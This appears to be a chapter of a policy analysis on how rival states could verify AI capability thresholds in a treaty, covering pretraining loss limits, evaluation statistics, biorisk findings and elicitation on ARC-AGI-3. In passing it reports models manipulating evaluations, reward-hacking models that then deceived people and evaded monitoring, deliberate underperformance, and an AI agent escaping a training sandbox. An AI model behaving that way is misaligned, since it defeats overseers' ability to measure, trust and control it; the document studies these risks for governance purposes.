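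A trigger based on a dangerous capability may also come too late. This is Shlomit Wagman's main concern in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that combats money laundering. She wrote in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" within companies, between companies and governments, and eventually with China.

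Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs, and that specified development steps slow or pause when those signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. The agreement would cover a few catastrophes that neither country wants, such as losing control of a model that can copy itself or build its own successors. Wagman argues that intervention may no longer work if the countries wait until a model can do these things, and that they can reach this agreement without agreeing about privacy, censorship or military AI.

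Her possible warning signs include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does on its own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in the use of compute;
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

B could observe some unusual increases in compute from outside, but it would need cooperation from people inside A's laboratories to see most of the others. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei has proposed, could watch for them. Wagman points out that this solves the problem within a laboratory but not between strategic rivals, because Washington would still need a reason to believe an evaluator in Beijing. She aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side prefers to comply,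 though she doesn't expect verification to be perfect.

Acting early also means acting on weaker evidence. A steep rise in automated research might mean that an AI is close to designing its own successor, or only that a company has automated a lot of routine engineering. Comparing capabilities with safeguards would be even harder, because the two have no common unit. A and B could express each warning sign as a number, but they would be pausing over something that is not dangerous in itself. That may well be worthwhile if the pause is short and easy to lift, but it would be far too weak a reason to leave a treaty.

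### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's preferred measure comes from inside the training process. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure how well it does this, testers give it text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

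loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text. Perplexity expresses the same result as e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

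Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this number measures most of what matters about progress. In his view, the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their losses and base shared safety standards on them. He also published OpenAI's figures, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

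The loss figures cover 13 models and come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

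Under his proposal, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. For A and B, this would be a tightening trigger, with the restriction starting at the limit and ending at the milestone. They would have to define the milestone as carefully as the limit, or they would argue about whether A's monitoring was good enough.

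Loss has advantages as a legal measure. It is one number, calculated from a fixed text, so nobody has to decide whether a model that solved a task on its tenth attempt has succeeded. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, made this point in a personal comment, arguing that efficiency gains seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

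In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the older rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years, but at the newer rate it would take less than six months. A and B would have to plan for such changes, because a limit that seemed far off when they signed could start to apply before the monitoring was ready.

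The same figures also show that loss fails to measure much of a model's capability. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. He still supports publishing the numbers and thinks they are most useful at first for comparing models from the same family. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of held-out data was small.

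### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His best evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs, such as working code. Pretraining loss can't register what a model learns there. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures:

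| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

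GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, although their losses are almost identical. If A and B had set their limit at 0.88, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic made the index, so another company might score the models somewhat differently, but the pattern fits Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's curve.

Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure, because the training setup and the format of the evaluation can affect the result. Since a lower loss means a stronger model, a developer trying to stay within a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction, which is easy to arrange. Ivanov gives a contrived but valid example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026). A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but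 it could be extremely capable in every other way. Developers might find subtler versions of this trick.

Even without cheating, a model with lower loss can be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one, because the measure penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.001 in the other. Its loss is 0.79. Another model always gives the correct token 0.48 and a wrong token 0.52, so its first choice is wrong every time, but its loss is only 0.73. This example is artificial, and large models usually become more capable as their loss falls. The mismatch matters more when two models are close to a legal limit and a small difference in loss decides which one has to stop.

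Kaplan also fears that if a limit on loss kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning trains a model to obtain rewards, and the model may find ways to do so that its developers never intended. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the debate, cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit on loss could therefore increase the danger by pushing developers towards this kind of training, even if pretraining loss didn't change.

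Loss values are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. A limit of 0.70 would therefore set a different standard in A's laboratories than in B's.

A and B could solve much of this with a shared test text and a calculation that doesn't depend on how each model divides the text. Ivanov did something similar for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But for a closed model, B's inspectors would need to run the version from before later training, or trust A's report of the result. A would be reluctant to give a rival access to one of its most valuable secrets. Loss is harder to check than compute, though measuring it takes much less human judgment than testing whether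 a model could help build a weapon.

### How much could a loss limit slow AI down?

Ivanov also tried to measure how much progress would continue if developers could not lower their pretraining loss. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each model, he took its release date, the perplexity of the model it was built from, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. He then fitted a linear equation that predicts the score from perplexity and release date. The date term measures how much scores rose over time with perplexity held constant.

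The answer was 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the best open-weight models' overall improvement of 13.3 points a year (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov says that this is far from certain. His sample has only nineteen models, and he had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. The estimate held up when he measured perplexity on web text or other material instead of code, which answers one criticism of OpenAI's figures. But the models' developers were free to improve pretraining and later training together. Under a cap, they could improve only the later stages and the use of computation when a model answers. They would probably work harder on both, so progress could be faster than the estimate implies.

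Halving the pace would still have some value for A and B, particularly if the extra time let them improve their monitoring. But it would not justify treating the loss limit as a limit on danger, because a model's abilities could keep rising for years while its loss stayed the same.

### What OpenAI's proposal leaves open

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave the idea more prominence on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This puts the burden on the developer that wants to go further, whereas under Coordinated Pausing work continues until a test reveals danger.

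The statement favours perplexity as the measure and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the statement is presented as a starting point. Still, no company could break the rule as it stands, because there is no number to exceed and nobody to declare that a company has exceeded it.

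Kaplan's reply goes further on how to check the measure. The Rupture Brief reports that he suggests independent testers and evaluators embedded in laboratories could do this, and that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming the measure. He would also track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, which brings back some of the difficulties of capability tests.

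Altman and Brockman also report that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The pause came after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI was responding to this incident, not to an agreed limit on pretraining loss, so a treaty with only that limit might have let the same work continue.

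## How does a test score become a finding that a threshold was crossed?

A company can stop work on a model because an incident has worried its managers, but if government A wants government B to stop, it needs a finding that B is bound to accept. A test score alone is not enough, because government A also has to connect the score to a harm that both governments fear. It has to describe a scenario in which a model causes that harm, derive tasks from the scenario that a tester can safely set, and argue that the model's score on those tasks shows it has crossed the threshold. B can defeat the conclusion by disputing any one of these steps, even if it accepts the rest.

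### From a feared harm to a score

AI developers already rely on an argument like this one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, reconstruct it from the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for the dangerous acts, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the company restricts the model or stops training it. Applied to the A–B clause, the argument might look like this:

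| Step | A's argument | B's possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to scenario | Both parties fear a long blackout, which a criminal gang could cause by using a model to break into a grid operator | Engineers would restore the power by hand within hours |
| Scenario to tasks | The 100 tasks are break-ins to simulated networks | Nobody is defending the simulated networks |
| Tasks to score | The model solved 52 tasks | It solved some of them by cheating |
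| Score to finding | 52% is above the threshold of 50% | Another run might have given 48% |

None of these replies is especially strong, but the doubts add up. If a neutral judge thought each of the four steps was 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the whole argument would have a 0.9^4, or about 66%, chance of holding.

Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind a test of an existing model: that the evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Developers need these assumptions to argue that a model is safe, but a treaty that uses the test to show that a model is dangerous needs something different from the proxy tasks.

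Evaluators can conclude that a model is below the threshold because it failed a proxy test only if they show that the real attack requires the tested ability. If the model passes, they must show that this ability is enough, or nearly enough, to carry out the attack before finding that it crossed the threshold. As with the biology questions that stand in for weapons work, a failure is stronger evidence that a model is below the threshold than a pass is that it is above. Even a failure isn't conclusive, because a model that can't break into a system might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

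Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can study what criminals would try and give themselves better access to the model than the public has. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, since it might find a route no human had considered or underperform on purpose.

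A trigger meant to take effect before the danger arrives depends on further assumptions, including that a milder "precursor" ability always appears before the dangerous one, and that the gap between the two, measured in training compute, is wide enough for evaluators to run a test inside it. If A tests its models each time their training compute doubles, but the dangerous ability follows the precursor after an increase of only 50%, the models could gain both abilities between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart say that no method exists for predicting the size of this gap, or even whether there is one.

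Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. A and B could adopt the first part by listing in the treaty the assumptions they accept, which would leave less to argue about after an alarming result. The requirement to halt would be much harder to agree on. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so strictly applying the rule would stop frontier development almost immediately.

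### What a score of 46 or 58 can show

Suppose B accepts the scenario and the tasks, and the parties disagree only about the score. A model that solves 46 of the 100 tasks might solve 52 of another hundred that are equally hard. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the score. A standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

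[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 46 gives an interval of about 37% to 56%, and a score of 58 gives about 48% to 67%. Both intervals contain the 50% threshold, so neither score establishes whether the model is over it. The model must solve at least 60 tasks for the whole interval to lie above 50%, and no more than 40 for the whole interval to lie below. With any score from 41 to 59, both parties can reasonably argue their case.

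The scores that A's and B's engineers reported earlier, 52 and 41, are both in this range. If each team had drawn its own 100 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 or more about one time in eight. But the teams used the same tasks, so neither had an easier set. More of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in how they ran the test.

A could reply that the interval is irrelevant because the clause refers to a success rate on the agreed suite, not to an underlying ability. On that reading, a score of 52 exceeds the threshold of 50, and A would probably win under the ordinary-meaning rule. But the trigger would then depend partly on luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of solving 50 or more tasks out of 100. If the parties tested ten such models, each on a fresh set of tasks, the chance of at least one setting off the trigger would be 87%.

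A longer test would reduce the role of luck. For a true rate near 50%, the number of tasks needed for a margin of 5 percentage points either way is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / margin² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Halving the margin of error from 5 points to 2.5 takes four times as many tasks, or about 1,540. Some models will score too close to the threshold to tell whether they crossed it, however long the test is.

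The calculation also assumes the tasks are independent. Cyberattack tasks often come in families, and a model that can exploit a flaw in one task can probably exploit a similar flaw in another. The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks needed by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each family and r is the correlation between results within it. With families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so the parties would need about 1,155 tasks for the same 5-point margin. The original 100 tasks would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, with a margin of about 17 points.

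Good tasks can be very scarce, particularly in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI wanted unpublished experiments and collected 21 results from seven academics. If graders marked each answer right or wrong, 21 independent results would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and results from the same academic may well be related. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, which seems right given its size.

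### How many alarms would be false?

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose that A and B test 100 models, that 10 of them are really over the line, and that the test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. It flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models. It also flags 9 of the 90 safe ones, so half of the 18 alarms are false. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

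P(over the line | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

If the test flagged one of B's models, B could accept everything A said about the test's accuracy and still argue that the finding was no more likely to be right than wrong.

The parties could require a second test before any serious consequences followed. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about nine in ten of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But the two tests together would catch only about 8 of the 10 dangerous models. Running the same suite again would help much less, because a task that overstates a model's ability will probably do so both times.

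As models improve and more of them cross the line, alarms become more reliable and clearances less so. Once half of all models are over the line, 90% of alarms are correct, but one in ten of the models that the test clears is dangerous, compared with about one in 80 when dangerous models were rare. A and B would therefore need to reinterpret results even if the test never changed. They would also have to agree on the proportion of dangerous models, which nobody can observe directly and which B has an interest in saying is low.

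### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A rule-in finding shows that a model has a capability, and one convincing demonstration can be enough. If a model breaks into a realistic, defended network without cheating while both parties watch, B can't plausibly say the model is unable to do it. A rule-out finding, which is that a model lacks a capability, is a claim about every prompt, tool and user the model might encounter, and evaluators can try only some of them.

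Even many failed attempts can leave a substantial risk that a model will succeed. If a model tries a type of break-in 100 times and always fails, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about 3%, because n failures without a success give a limit of roughly 3/n. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts on similar targets would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the methods the evaluators tried.

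Many results neither show that a threshold was crossed nor rule it out, which is one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026. According to a summary of its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for them. A party to a treaty would be much less willing to idle its data centres because another party's evaluators could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed.

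The wording of the trigger determines which finding the parties need. The A–B clause opens a review when a model reaches 50%, so A needs a rule-in finding. If the clause let training continue only after tests showed that a model was below 50%, B would need a rule-out finding, and every inconclusive result would count against B. Barnett and Thiergart favour this kind of rule. Statistics can't settle who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, because that is a question about the legal burden of proof.

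### Anthropic's biology findings in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind. CB-2 used to mean helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

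Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic reached this finding largely by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had assessed three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that evade safety screening at DNA synthesis companies, and the model met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores reflect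 whether a design would work. The grading can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would fail in a laboratory.

Anthropic stated its conclusion about the CB-1 threshold with varying confidence. In the summary it judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but later it wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that this model's capabilities "may cross" it. The difference hardly matters to a company that applies the safeguards anyway, but in a treaty dispute a party would ask which statement was the finding.

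For CB-2, the automated test results were more worrying than the final judgment. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and design better ones, with little information about what the sequences did. It matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the American labour market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel sequences, and it relied heavily on experts who had worked with the model. They reported that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, gave overconfident estimates and occasionally misread the scientific literature.

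Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists. A could cite this exercise to argue that the model was already replacing scarce expertise, as CB-2 describes. B could cite the same exercise to answer that the specialists still scored slightly higher and caught a technical problem the model had missed.

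An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers object that so much of the finding rests on subjective judgments from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. A treaty party would have even more reason to object, since it would be relying on a rival's experts.

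Anthropic made the same judgment about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but he wants to know what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He also expects a step change at some point, when someone finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. He is not convinced that Anthropic's method will detect that change in advance.

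Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose a weapons project has five stages, and with a model's help a team has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the last. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a new model raises the chance for the last stage to 80%, the average across the stages rises from 73% to 88%, which looks like ordinary progress, but the chance of completing the project rises from about 3% to about 52%.

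If the parties compare each new model only with the one before, they may see a series of modest gains and miss the one that matters. A single final threshold makes this worse because, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues, each missing ability becomes a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. If the parties fixed intermediate levels in advance, partial evidence would be a reason to escalate. These levels would probably suit a review trigger, where a false alarm does little harm, but they still might not catch a weakness that disappears between two tests.

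### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The parties could shorten the argument by measuring whether AI helps people do the dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial that came close to this, the one in Musheno's example. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

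Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach the goals, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

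The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

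These results don't rule out a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

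Even at its actual size, the trial required more than 22,000 hours of paid time from participants, who attended 37 sessions on average, as well as a laboratory, staff and materials. A and B could perhaps afford one such trial a year, but not one for every new model. The trial also took eight weeks, twice the time the A–B clause allows before a review must open, and the results came out nearly eight months after the first session. Requiring B to pause training until a trial was complete would delay each model by many months, but if B could keep training, it would already have replaced the tested model by the time the results came out.

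The participants began with Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others. GPT-5 became available around the sixth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. By November 2026, Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5.2. People have also had more practice with AI since the trial, so a repeat might produce different results for reasons unrelated to the models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

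A trial like this may be more useful for checking quicker tests than for triggering a treaty clause directly. Leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks when very few of the novices could finish the laboratory work with the models' help. If the parties ran both kinds of test on the same models every year or two, they would learn roughly how much a model with a given benchmark score helps novices in the laboratory, and could adjust the threshold.

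Treaty drafters would still have to choose between restricting a model when dangerous help cannot be ruled out and restricting it only when such help has been demonstrated. Anthropic had been unable to rule out dangerous help from Claude Opus 4, which the AI group could use from the first day. A clause that required such help to be ruled out would have restricted the model in 2025, while one that required a significant effect in a trial like this one would not have, and the evidence would not have shown that either clause was wrong.

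## How much does the result depend on who runs the test and how hard they try?

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human, and it gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but several groups have run the same models on them under different conditions, so the results are good evidence of how much the conditions matter.

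Suppose A and B had agreed to pause training when any model scored 85% on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra belonged to A. A would cite Astra's 70.3% score and continue training, while B would cite its 100% score and demand a pause. B could also point to ARC Prize's *Results*, a public list that gives one score per model and shows only the higher score for Astra. If the treaty named the test but not the setup, its ordinary meaning would fit either score.

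The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier version of the model, treats the standard score as a comparison of models under equal conditions and the adapted score as a measure of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

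The 100% figure is better for a treaty about danger, because an attacker will use whatever features the developer sells. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapted setup preserves, so B's inspectors would depend on software from the company they were testing.

The official way of running the test can also change. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* criticized the standard setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, it was reporting scores both with and without those settings. Under a treaty, a change like that could put a model over the threshold even if the model and the test's games stayed the same.

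### Where the elicitation gap comes from

The software around a model can greatly affect its score. Three groups ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without changing the model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports the highest score.

| Who ran the test | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Standard | 13.3% |
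| OpenAI | Keeps earlier reasoning and summarises long histories | 38.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them | 95.35% |

OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings roughly tripled the score and cut the amount of text the model produced to about a sixth. OpenAI uses the changed settings in its own products, so the standard test had understated what paying customers could already get from the model.

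Tools can add abilities that the model lacks on its own. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during the games, the model built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't give a separate score for them.

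A could object that a tool-assisted score reflects the software's capabilities rather than the model's. Evaluators could check this by testing a much weaker model with the same software. If the weaker model did almost as well, that would support A's objection, though B might still worry about anyone who had the software.

The wording of prompts also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the software. Zeng and colleagues tell the model to work like a physicist by guessing a rule, checking it against what happens and using it to plan. They also use a program that makes the model follow that instruction, and their score doesn't show how much the instruction and the program each contributed.

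Further training can draw out abilities that prompts don't reach. It can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may need versions without safety training and the right to train them further. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 in Jared Kaplan's comparison gives some idea of what later training can add. But training on that scale is done by developers and goes far beyond what an inspector would do in a test.

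Training a model during a test also raises the question of when it becomes a different model. If B's inspectors train A's model for two weeks and its score rises from 45 to 55, B will argue that the model already had the ability, and A will argue that B's training created it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* shows that this can be a practical problem. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on the test's public practice puzzles, but OpenAI later released a different version.

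The number of attempts can matter as much as the software. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of the 100 cyberattack tasks in the A–B clause, it will solve about 20 of them with one attempt each. With k independent attempts, its chance on each task is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, it would score about 20% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts, it would score about 89% if a single success counts as solving the task, which would put it well above a treaty threshold of 50%. A model that always solves 20 of the tasks and never the other 80 would also score 20% with one attempt per task, but extra attempts would not raise its score. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only by repeating the tasks.

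People benefit from this kind of pooling too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the original ARC test scored 97% and 98%, but between them solved every task. To get their 95.35%, Zeng and colleagues reran, with more reasoning, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. An AI system can also use feedback from one attempt to improve the next. ARC Prize (2025) describes one such system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, that reached 54% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $30 a task. At that price, 100 tasks would cost about $3,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

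Developers also let users choose how much computing time a model spends on reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including with no extra reasoning. Two testers who each tried a different setup would therefore disagree about how much reasoning effort matters.

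Testers don't always have time to try every effort level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort, the only level ARC Prize tried on that benchmark because the testing window was short. If one treaty party controls when another party's inspectors get access to a model, it also has some control over how hard they can try.

### Why a score is a lower bound

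Unless luck or cheating inflated it, a score shows that a model can do at least that well. Another tester may find a better method, but that doesn't make the first result wrong. For example, Opus 5 scored about 30% when ARC Prize tested it. NVIDIA later put it into an agent system with a long-term memory and a supervisor that redirected it when it got stuck, and it scored 100% on the public games. NVIDIA warns against attributing the whole rise to its system, since ARC Prize had used different games and a different level of effort. Still, the earlier score was clearly a poor guide to what people could do with the model.

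If A reports that its model scored 30%, B can therefore accept the number and still deny that the model is below the threshold. A would have to show that its evaluators had tried hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible when the risk is misuse by people, but not, at present, when the risk is a model acting on its own.

A lower bound on performance is enough to show that a model has a capability, because a better testing method can only strengthen that finding. The exception is a system that performs well because its tools contain the solution. The evaluators would therefore still need to describe the whole setup and let B repeat the test.

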